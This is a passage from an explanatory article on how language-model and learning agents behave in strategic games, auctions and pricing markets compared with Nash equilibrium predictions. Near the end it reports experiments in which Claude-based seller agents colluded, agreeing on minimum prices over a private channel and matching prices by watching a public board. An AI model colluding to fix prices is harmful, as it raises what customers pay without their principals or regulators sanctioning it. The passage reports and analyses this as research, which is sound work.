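Foster also tested the models without any strategic element, telling them to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter the rest of the time. When the odds were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Showing the models their own past choices made them alternate or fill quotas. Asked for even odds, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Fair coin tosses would almost never split evenly in all 48.

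A tool that returned random numbers nearly solved this problem. Haiku's average error in following the stated odds fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, and the other models improved by similar amounts. In the game, though, the models chose whether to use the tool. Haiku used it for nearly every decision, but Gemini used it for only 38% of decisions with the largest prize. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied the choices of Gemini or any of the open-weight models could earn roughly 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Foster found no significant gain against Haiku or Luna.

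A principal is at risk because an opponent may already know its agent's habits. An opponent who has learned these habits by bargaining with one firm's agent may be able to exploit them against every other firm that uses the same model and a similar prompt.

Predictable play can make sense when the opponent is predictable too. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, each with patterns that a careful player could exploit. The equilibrium is to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. This gives an opponent nothing to exploit, but it wins only a third of the rounds on average.

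Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and found the patterns sooner. The open-weight GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. Every alternative that Wang and colleagues tried predicted both people and models much better than Nash equilibrium did. In the best simple descriptions, all the players tracked the opponent's habits without considering that the opponent might be tracking theirs. An agent that stuck to the equilibrium would have earned its principal less. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but this main lesson doesn't depend on the models.

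### Cooperation and retaliation

Games that mix shared and conflicting interests matter more for delegation, because the agents' choices affect the total payoff as well as how it is divided. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,224 ten-round games between GPT-4 and four other models, all now long out of date.

In each round of their prisoner's dilemma, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. A lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. The players knew the game would last ten rounds, so theory predicts defection throughout. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds anyway and scored 80 each, compared with the 50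 each they would have scored by always defecting.

GPT-4 was much harsher with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again, and ended with 90 points to the program's 10. If it had forgiven the program after the first round, GPT-4 would have scored 72 and the program 82. Retaliating gained GPT-4 18 points and left the program with 72 fewer. GPT-4 remained harsh when the wording and the order of the options were changed, but it started cooperating again when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

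GPT-4 could also lower its own payoff by sticking to one choice. In the "battle of the sexes", two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that activity gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they don't, both get nothing. People often take turns, which would give each an average of 8.5. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 and the program averaged 3.5. GPT-4 could predict the alternation from the fifth round but didn't act on the prediction.

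When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against this version scored higher in the battle of the sexes but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

More recent models seem better at restoring cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, April 2026) tested agents based on Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce. The agents settled on the Nash equilibrium when the prompt told them to consider only the current round.

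In a two-player game over several rounds, the agents started at the equilibrium but moved away from it. Each agent's profit was its own output multiplied by the difference between 15 and total output, so in equilibrium each produced 5 units and earned 25. One agent then cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75 units. This gave them 28.1 each, the highest combined profit possible. If the principals are sellers, their customers pay for that gain through higher prices.

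Yao and colleagues then made one player produce too much. The opposing agent raised its output to 5, and went back to 3.75 as soon as that player cut its output. Near the end of the game, the agents stopped cooperating and played best responses, as theory would suggest. Cooperation also broke down when the agents had very different payoffs, and when agents in larger groups could see only the total output.

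It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the model and how much from the prompt. One prompt, for a related game about sharing network capacity, stated that everyone would gain from lower bids and instructed the agent to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. Cooperation under that prompt shows that agents can follow a cooperative plan, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

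*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) measures welfare when each model plays copies of itself, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the equilibrium with the lowest welfare and 1 is the best joint outcome. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which were the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and the battle of the sexes.

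Eight open-weight models scored below 0 in coordination games and in congestion games like the one with the two cars, with scores as low as −0.49. An equilibrium forecast would therefore have been too pessimistic for people represented by the two commercial models and too optimistic for people represented by many of the open-weight ones. Because every model played against itself, the scores are little evidence of how it would do against someone else's agent.

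Models also differ in how much they cooperate. In the 121 games from Barcelona, Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested three small models and found average cooperation of 40% for Llama, 57% for Qwen and 72% for Mistral. Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, while Llama's pattern across the games looked a lot like people's. These are 2024 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their exact rates matter less than the differences between them. Switching suppliers could change how an agent behaves even if the payoffs stay the same.

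### Wording and cheap talk

A Nash equilibrium depends only on the players, their options and their payoffs, but language models' choices also depend on how the prompt presents them. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models in August 2026 and found that swapping the order of the two actions cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

Presenting the same information differently, such as in a table instead of a sentence, affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as a moral framing, a different personality for the agent or an instruction to reason step by step, affected it in 56 of 111. For a principal, a prompt's formatting is probably less of a risk than its background story, though one bad case of formatting could cause a large loss.

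How an experimenter collects answers can also matter. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama to reply with just a label, its cooperation looked almost random. Its cooperation resembled people's only after they prompted it to reason through the game and had a second model discard replies with faulty logic, a filter that an agent at work may not have.

Agents that represent different people can often talk to each other before they act. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Such messages can help in games where the players need to coordinate, but they shouldn't matter in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant whatever the players promise.

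In September, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*) tested four small, older-generation models from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models played four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in six settings such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round.

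The agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Much of the switching without messages made no strategic sense. In the game Harmony, cooperating is the dominant action and two cooperators get 5 each per round, yet most Qwen agents switched after every round. Pairs that both cooperated in one round and both defected in the next alternated between 5 and 0 each, for an average of 2.5.

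The messages also made agents cooperate more, including in the prisoner's dilemma, and payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, depending on the game. Qwen seemed to respond to the content of the messages. In replays of past games, its partner's real message steadied its choices much more than irrelevant text in the same format did. The other models showed no such clear pattern.

Talking made behaviour less stable in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all 5 had a social or team framing. Stable behaviour isn't always good for principals. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents, those that could talk all switched to defection together.

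### How far ahead models think

In the guessing game, Trencsenyi and colleagues compared people with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now superseded. Their prompts ranged from a bare description of the game to a full biography for the agent. With the most elaborate set-up, Haiku came within 0.02 levels of the human average. Sonnet, the stronger model, was between about one and three levels away. At the largest gap, its average guess would have been about 9, while people averaged 29.

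Thinking more deeply than people is an advantage in the two-player version, where 0 never loses, but it can be a mistake with many players. If the others average 30, the winning guess is about 20, and an agent that guesses 0 will probably lose. The same can happen in the traveller's dilemma. Against a student who claimed 300 when the penalty was 5, an agent that claimed the equilibrium amount would have earned 185 cents, compared with 304 for a claim of 299. An agent therefore needs to think deeply and also know how deeply its opponents think.

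Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, combined level-k with quantal response to measure this in 22 models, which newer ones have since replaced. In their method, a player at level k chooses action a with probability

exp(γkU_k(a)) / Σ_b exp(γkU_k(b)),

where U_k(a) is the payoff it expects against a mixture of lower-level players, and γ sets how precisely it chooses. Deeper thinkers therefore also make fewer mistakes. Jia and colleagues had each model play each of 13 games 30 times, then estimated the average level that best fitted its choices.

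The results varied widely from game to game. OpenAI's o1 had an estimated level of 4.7 in a game of pure conflict but 0.1 in a prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 had the reverse pattern, with 0.1 in the game of pure conflict and 2.7 in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the best response at every level above 0, so a model that often cooperates gets a low score whether it reasons shallowly or cares about the other player's payoff. The low score therefore doesn't show that o1 couldn't understand the game.

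Shallow reasoning can be fixed from outside the model. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-70B, an old model whose direct answers were easy to exploit, respond to its own earlier strategies. They used simulated games to pick the best responses and repeated the process level by level. The resulting strategies were stronger and harder to exploit. A principal with a weak model could use a similar procedure, but would need to know the rules and payoffs well enough to simulate the game.

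### Do models just remember these games?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model might be repeating answers from its training data instead of working out what to do. If so, experiments with famous games would be weak evidence of how agents will behave in a supplier negotiation that nobody has written about.

Disguising a familiar game is one way to test whether models work out how to play or rely on memory. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote tic-tac-toe in several ways without changing the underlying game, and had models play 100 games of each version. They played about as well as they did in the undisguised game. They often recognised tic-tac-toe behind the milder disguises, so memory could have helped them there. But they recognised it far less often behind the heavier disguises, and their play was not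 much worse. This is good evidence that models can work out some games from the rules, although tic-tac-toe involves no trust, bargaining or hidden choices.

A harder test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points instead of nothing for refusing an offer, so it should reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above 40. Each model faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points.

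Only one of the twelve models switched from refusing to accepting offers at the right point, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Two others moved part of the way towards that point, and two moved in the wrong direction. Another began to distinguish good offers from bad ones only after the payoffs changed, but then switched where people usually do in the ordinary game.

That last case does look like memory, but three of the models never developed a clear cut-off, which looks more like weak reasoning. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf turned off the reasoning mode in those that had one. The results are therefore a reason to be wary of small agents that answer without reasoning first, but a poor guide to the strongest current models.

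Memory also can't explain why models so often miss the equilibrium in famous games. Matching pennies is a textbook example, and the newer models in Foster's experiment could often calculate its solution. They still chose the action with the bigger prize, as the students in Virginia had done in 2001.

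## Do learning and pricing algorithms settle where equilibrium says?

Most of the players in those experiments had little chance to learn. An algorithm that bids for advertising space or sets prices in an online shop, however, may play much the same game thousands of times a day and adjust after every round. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that learning from repeated play doesn't always lead to a Nash equilibrium. If it did, it wouldn't matter much how the agents played at first. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), Shapley's result overturned a widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for expecting equilibrium play.

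Shapley studied a learning rule called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the other's record of past moves. In a version of his game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point for picking the number just below the first player's, counting 3 as the number below 1.

| | Second picks 1 | Second picks 2 | Second picks 3 |
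|---|---|---|---|
| First picks 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First picks 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First picks 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players pick at random and get 1/3 each on average. If both have been picking 1, the second player does better by switching to 3. The first follows to 3, the second moves on to 2, the first follows again, and they keep cycling through the six cells where someone gets a payoff. Each lap takes longer than the last because a longer record of past play takes more rounds to outweigh, so even the long-run frequencies never settle. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the moves also cycle, but the frequencies approach one third each. The cycling doesn't hurt the players. Together they get 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium, because they avoid the cells where neither gets anything.

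### What low regret guarantees

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight. Over T rounds, player i's average regret is

max_a (1/T) Σ_t u_i(a, s_−i^t) − (1/T) Σ_t u_i(s^t),

where s^t is the combination of moves in round t, s_−i^t is what the others did in that round, and a can be any of player i's actions. If a pricing agent earned 40 a day last year and would have earned 45 a day by charging 9.99 throughout, its regret is 5 a day. The calculation keeps the rivals' prices as they were, although the rivals might have reacted to a steady 9.99.

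The average regret of several simple algorithms falls towards zero whatever the other players do. One of them, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of the actions that did well or would have done well. The upper bound on its average regret after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

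A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, by committing to its best fixed action for the whole run. If every player's regret falls to zero, the frequencies of the players' combinations of moves approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action.

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many patterns in which the players' moves are correlated. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two bidders who each value an item at 1. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a Nash equilibrium, both bid about 1 and earn next to nothing. If instead their bids always match, at 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 for a quarter of the rounds each, and each bidder wins half of the ties, each earns an average of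 0.271 per round. The best fixed bid would earn slightly less than 0.27, so neither has any regret, and the seller gets an average of 0.46 instead of 1. For any coarse correlated equilibrium, one can construct low-regret algorithms that converge to it. A forecaster who knows only that the bidders' agents have low regret therefore knows little about the price.

Low-regret learners get closer to equilibrium in some games than in others. If eliminating dominated strategies one after another leaves a single outcome, they reach it. In a simple market where firms choose quantities, like the earlier Cournot example, the learners' average play reaches the Nash equilibrium. Blum and Mansour's 2007 chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* shows that low regret also brings overall traffic flow close to a Nash equilibrium when there are very many drivers, each too small to affect the others.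 It also explains that algorithms meeting a stricter standard of regret reach a correlated equilibrium, which a mediator could also produce by recommending moves.

No fast learning rule is likely to find an equilibrium in every game, because finding one is computationally hard. Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but not that it can be found quickly. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. Solving a problem in this class is like following a path from a known start to an end that must exist, when each step reveals only the next and the path can be extremely long. Most computer scientists doubt that there is a general shortcut. If a learning rule always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, anyone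 could find equilibria quickly by simulating it. The result concerns the worst cases. Small games are easy to solve, and so are two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Welfare without convergence

Even if play never settles, we may be able to say how well the players do. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) compares the best achievable outcome with the worst that low-regret players can produce. Players in a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so this "price of total anarchy" is at least as large as the price of anarchy, which makes the same comparison for the worst Nash equilibrium. In several broad classes of games, the two are equal.

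In one example from Blum and colleagues, souvenir sellers choose each day where to set up their stands, and tourists buy from the first stand they find. With 120 tourists and 4 sellers, an equal split would give each seller 30. If one seller stayed at home, the other three would share all 120 tourists, so at least one of them would get 40 or more. The missing seller could set up in the same spot and take half of those, or at least 20. So every seller gets at least 20 in any Nash equilibrium. Blum and colleagues prove that a seller with low regret also averages at least 20 in the long run, even if the other sellers' agents behave erratically or maliciously. With n tourists and k sellers, the guarantee is n/(2k − 2).

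Roughgarden's smoothness bounds also hold when drivers have low regret. Low regret means that a driver's average delay is no more than if it had always taken the road it takes when total delay is lowest. Applying the smoothness inequality to every round then shows that average total delay is, as before, at most 2.5 times the minimum when delays rise linearly with traffic.

The match fails when jobs choose among several servers and social cost is the load on the busiest one. With two servers, the worst ratio to the optimum is 3/2 for both low-regret players and Nash equilibrium. With n servers, the worst ratio for low-regret players grows at least as fast as √n, much faster than in Nash equilibrium. This is possible because each job can have a short wait on average even if one server or another is overloaded in every round.

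Learners can also do much better than in any equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) describes a game in which three players in a ring each choose heads or tails. A player who matches the previous player gets nothing, one who plays heads against tails gets 1, and one who plays tails against heads gets M. If M is 9, the only Nash equilibrium has each player choosing heads 10% of the time and getting 0.9 on average, for a total of 2.7.

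Three players in a ring can't all differ from the player before them, so the best they can do is have one match. They then get 9, 1 and 0, or 10 in total. The player who got 0 will want to switch, but that makes the next player match, so the match moves around the ring while the total stays at 10. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, under a continuous version of multiplicative weights, play approaches this cycle unless all three players start with the same probabilities. The total payoff ends up nearly four times as high as in equilibrium. For larger odd rings, *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which the same thing happens. With five players and an M of 3, the total approaches 8, compared with 3.75 in equilibrium.

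These games were constructed to illustrate a point, and other learning rules can do badly. Blum and colleagues mention a game in which each player could guarantee itself a payoff of 1 in every round, but players who always respond to the latest moves earn almost nothing if there are many of them. A low-regret algorithm would earn that 1. Forecasting welfare may therefore require knowing which learning rule the agents use as well as the payoffs.

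### Misleading your own bidding agent

All of these learners pursued the goals they were given, but Kolumbus and Nisan asked whether people should give them the right goals. In their model, two users each report to a learning agent how much an item is worth to them. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items, and each tries to get the best result for its user as if the reported value were true.

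In a second-price auction with two bidders, the winner pays the other bidder's bid. People who bid for themselves have no reason to lie about their value, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If two users value the item at 1 and 0.5, the textbook forecast is that the first user wins and pays 0.5. In simulations where the users' agents bid using multiplicative weights, the first user's agent won nearly every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average.

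The price was low because the losing agent had stopped learning. Early on, the first user's agent learned to bid above 0.5. After that, the second user's agent lost every auction and earned nothing whatever it bid, so it got no feedback favoring 0.5 over 0.1 and kept bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this always happens with two multiplicative-weights agents whose users have different values. The outcome is consistent with equilibrium in a broad sense, because a second-price auction also has Nash equilibria in which the loser bids below its user's value, but it isn't the truthful equilibrium that auction designers count on.

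This gives users a reason to lie. Suppose one user values the item at 0.4 and the other truthfully reports 0.5. If the first user is also truthful, their agent loses and they gain nothing. If they report a value of 1 instead, their agent wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27. They then gain about 0.13 per auction, and the item usually goes to the person who values it less.

The users are playing an agent design game in which each user's design is the value they report to their agent. The game has many equilibria. In these, the winning user exaggerates as much as possible, while the losing user can report anything from zero up to a limit somewhat below twice the winner's true value. The seller's revenue is close to half of the loser's report, so Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that they can't reasonably predict the revenue.

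In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids. People who bid for themselves should bid less than the item is worth to them, so textbooks treat this auction as less truthful than the second-price auction. With learning agents, however, the first-price auction is the one in which users should report their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan consider algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, that rarely choose an action with a clearly worse record than another. If two such agents' bids converge to any stable distribution, the agent with the higher reported value wins almost every time and pays about the other's reported value.

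The pattern with the four matching bids can't last under such algorithms. An agent that sometimes ties at 0 would have won those auctions outright by bidding 0.01, so it learns to stop bidding 0. The same then happens to the lowest remaining bid, and so on upwards. Each user ends up paying roughly the other's reported value, as in an ideal second-price auction, and neither gains by lying to their agent. The proof assumes that play converges, but Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations suggest that this assumption isn't needed for multiplicative weights.

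The advantage of first-price rules doesn't extend to every auction. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated two advertisers competing for two slots, one of which got twice as many clicks as the other. Both advertisers had a true value of 1, and each paid its own bid per click. The agents' bids rose together until one dropped to zero, then climbed again. In the equilibrium of the reporting game, one user claims an enormous value and the other claims about 0.54. Together the users keep 89% of the value created, compared with 67% in the Nash equilibrium of the auction itself. Each would rather be the one who exaggerates, but they both lose money if both exaggerate.

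Two bidders with fixed values are a simplification, and Kolumbus and Nisan expect sellers to lose less when there are many advertisers whose values vary. They also cite evidence from large advertising auctions that actual bids are largely consistent with low-regret learning. The outcome also depends on the details of the algorithm. In earlier work they discuss, agents that first bid at random for a long time did reach the truthful outcome of the second-price auction, because the losing agent had a chance to learn the value of higher bids. Payments between agents would upset that outcome again, and *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that bidders in a second-price auction would have a reason to pay one another to change how they bid.

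In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan show that the problem extends well beyond auctions. In one example, two firms compete in a Cournot market where each has a unit cost of 0.5 and price equals 1 minus total output. If both report their true costs to their agents, each earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 0.375, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32. In equilibrium, both firms report 0.4 and each earns only 1/50.

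This is the same trap as with the managers' sales bonuses, with the same proportional loss of 28%. A secret bonus had no effect on a rival who didn't know about it, but a learning agent responds to how much the other firm produces, so a firm can influence it without revealing any instructions. Secrecy therefore protects much less against strategic delegation when the delegates learn.

### Agents that reason about their opponents

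Unlike a low-regret algorithm, a language model can try to work out what its opponent is doing. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which agents that do this end up close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game without any special training. The theorem builds on 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

Each agent starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every round, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then picks one of these strategies at random according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang argues that this describes language models better than the usual assumption that players maximise their expected payoff exactly.

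Picking a single strategy can cost the agent something, but the loss is at most

1 − Σ_g p(g)²,

where p(g) is the probability that the agent gives to strategy g, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. This is the probability that two independent picks would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it loses at most about 0.02. As the agents learn, their predictions become accurate and their responses become nearly optimal. Players who respond nearly optimally to accurate predictions are close to an equilibrium by definition.

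According to Kang, two agents can learn about each other while both keep changing their behaviour, because they learn each other's rules for responding to what has happened, and those rules stay fixed even though the moves change. For example, an opponent that always copies your last move is easy to learn, however often it switches.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Each agent must have the opponent's actual strategy on its list, or at least give it some chance. This is hard to satisfy when the opponent is also learning, because the opponent's strategy then depends on what it believes about the agent. John Nachbar showed in the 1990s that players often can't both learn every possible strategy and respond optimally to it in every situation. Kang avoids this problem by requiring accurate predictions only for situations that arise. The agents must also be able to tell apart any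 strategies that call for different responses. The theorem excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors, and "eventually" could mean a very long time.

Kang tested the idea with pairs of agents running on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. The pairs played five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, and a market in which a seller can pass off bad goods as good ones. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. Some agents chose a move directly, some predicted the opponent's next move first, and some used the sampling method. For the sampling agents, a program simulated the possible responses and chose the best one.

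Between rounds 190 and 200, all three types almost always made moves consistent with some equilibrium, except the direct agents in the market with bad goods, which never did. But Kang counted both the single-round equilibrium and the main cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game as successes. In this prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, so agents could score perfectly whether their principals got the best joint result or nothing.

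A harder test required the agents to follow a particular cooperative plan. The sampling agents followed it at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the others never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy feedback, the sampling agents followed it 73% to 79% of the time, and the others at most 15%. However, the prompt described the plan and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. The results show that this method can sustain cooperation once each side expects it, but they are much weaker evidence that agents from different companies would find the same plan by themselves.

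Kang also proves that agents that think only about the next move tend towards an equilibrium of the single round. Yao and colleagues' short-sighted agents did the same in the Cournot game. The theorem implies that agents that plan further ahead will reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one, and the folk theorem allows a great many.

### Prices above cost

In pricing, how agents' users fare depends heavily on which equilibrium the agents reach. In the standard model, named after Joseph Bertrand, two or more sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest. If the sellers compete only once, the price should equal their cost or be within about a cent of it, because at any higher price a seller could undercut the rest by a cent and take the whole market.

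If the sellers compete every day, they can also keep the price high by threatening a price war, just as the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose N sellers share a profit of 1 per round and would earn nothing after anyone undercut the others. By the same kind of calculation, undercutting doesn't pay if a profit in the next round is worth at least 1 − 1/N of the same profit now, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Software that changes its prices daily or hourly easily meets this condition, because a day's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit. The software also has to detect price cuts quickly, which is easy when prices are online.

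Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that fairly simple learning algorithms could keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market without communicating. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) describes the algorithms' strategies as based on threats to retaliate against price cuts in later rounds. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer extended this work to language models in 2024 and found that prompts could steer them towards collusion. Kang cites research that linked algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations to higher margins in markets with few competitors.

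Newer models collude with little encouragement. In August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments in which three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

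Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price in the competitive equilibrium, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. To distinguish the two, we need to know how far the price is above cost. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but doesn't give those figures. All the sellers were Claude models, which probably made it easier for them to settle on the same price without talking. Sellers who use different companies' models might find this harder.

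High prices refute the forecast for a single round, since sellers earn more and buyers pay more than forecast. Whether high prices refute Nash equilibrium in general depends on why they stay high. If each agent holds its price because a cut would set off a price war, the agents may be in an equilibrium of the repeated game. If they haven't tried a lower price that would earn them more, they aren't in equilibrium. Hadfield and Koh give the second explanation, that the algorithms had explored too little.

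An experimenter can test whether a high price is an equilibrium or a failure to learn by forcing one agent to cut its price. If the others retaliate and the cut is unprofitable, the high price looks like an equilibrium. If they don't react and the agent earns more, it looks like a failure to learn, and more training or experimentation might bring prices down. Collina and colleagues list other possible causes, such as algorithms that react to rivals' current prices but are rarely updated, which lets a firm commit to matching any cut. They also note that the repeated game has equilibria at every price from the competitive one to the highest that buyers will pay, so predicting an equilibrium doesn't determine which price the agents will charge.

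### What one outsider changes

Most markets still include some sellers who don't use an AI agent. Collina and colleagues ask what happens to a high price when a person takes over pricing from one seller's agent. In their model, costs are zero and buyers will pay up to 1. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the person behaves like a low-regret learner.

If the agents all charge 1 and have committed to charging 0 forever after any price cut, the person soon tries a lower price and the market price falls to 0. The agents could instead threaten to drop only to 1/N. This still deters each agent from cutting its price, because it already earns 1/N by sharing the market. The person then learns to charge just under 1/N and wins every sale, so the market price stays at about 1/N.

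A short argument limits how high the price can stay. The sellers' profits add up to at most 1, so the least profitable seller earns some amount c that is no more than 1/N. In equilibrium, this seller can't gain by switching to a person, so the person also earns at most c. Low regret then means that no fixed price p would have earned more than c. All the rivals can therefore be charging more than p at most a fraction c/p of the time. Adding this up over all prices, the average market price is at most

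c + c ln(1/c),

which is no more than (1 + ln N)/N. This is about 0.70 with three sellers, 0.38 with eight and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues construct equilibria that reach this limit, and they show that a limit of the same order applies to any seller with no more than the median profit. One outsider therefore does a lot for buyers in a large market but may do little in a market with three firms, where collusion is easiest to begin with.

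It also matters which seller drops its agent. If the most profitable one does, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. If M sellers switch to low-regret pricing, the price can't exceed M/e^(M−1), whatever the remaining agents do. That bound is about 0.74 for two such sellers and 0.09 for five. The 0.74 is a worst case across all low-regret algorithms. This market works like a first-price auction in reverse, and ordinary algorithms such as multiplicative weights tend towards the competitive price in it.

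Laboratory experiments with people and pricing algorithms give some support to the idea that outsiders matter. Collina and colleagues cite two that found higher prices when more sellers used AI agents. In a third, prices could be lower in mixed markets than in markets with only people, because the sellers had trouble coordinating.

The protection depends on the agents carrying out threats they committed to before the person arrived. Collina and colleagues prove that if the agents can recognise the outsider and settle on a new equilibrium around that person's behaviour, the price can again stay close to 1 in a market of any size. Current language models can read a rival's prices and change their plans without retraining, as Anthropic's agents did with the listings board. They seem closer to agents that can adapt in this way than to agents bound by a fixed threat, so buyers probably shouldn't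 rely on a single outsider to keep prices down.

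## Do people delegate to machines as equilibrium theory says they should?

In theory, people who program a machine to play a game for them should tell it to do whatever they would have done themselves. Game theorists define a strategy as a complete plan, with a move for every situation that might come up. Someone who gives a machine a plan chooses from the same plans, with the same payoffs, as someone who plays in person, so the Nash equilibria are the same. This assumes that the machine can carry out any plan and that the other players can't see the plan before they choose their own. The second assumption didn't hold in the Berlin experiment with human managers, where everyone saw the contracts. In most experiments with machine delegates, people instruct them in private, so equilibrium theory gives people no reason to behave differently than they would in person, but they often do.

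### Deciding in advance

In a social dilemma such as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for everyone to choose selfishly, whether in person or through a machine. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied such dilemmas using self-driving cars and found that people cooperated more when they acted through a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that programming the machine led people to think more about the long-term consequences of their choices.

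Something similar happens in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, equilibrium theory predicts that the responder will accept almost any offer, so a proposer has no reason to be generous, with or without a machine. But in *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) found that people acted more fairly through machines than when dealing with each other directly. The result was the same when people stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation, without being told that they were programming anything, so deciding in advance seems to matter more than using a machine. De Melo and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people fall back on social norms when they have to write general rules.

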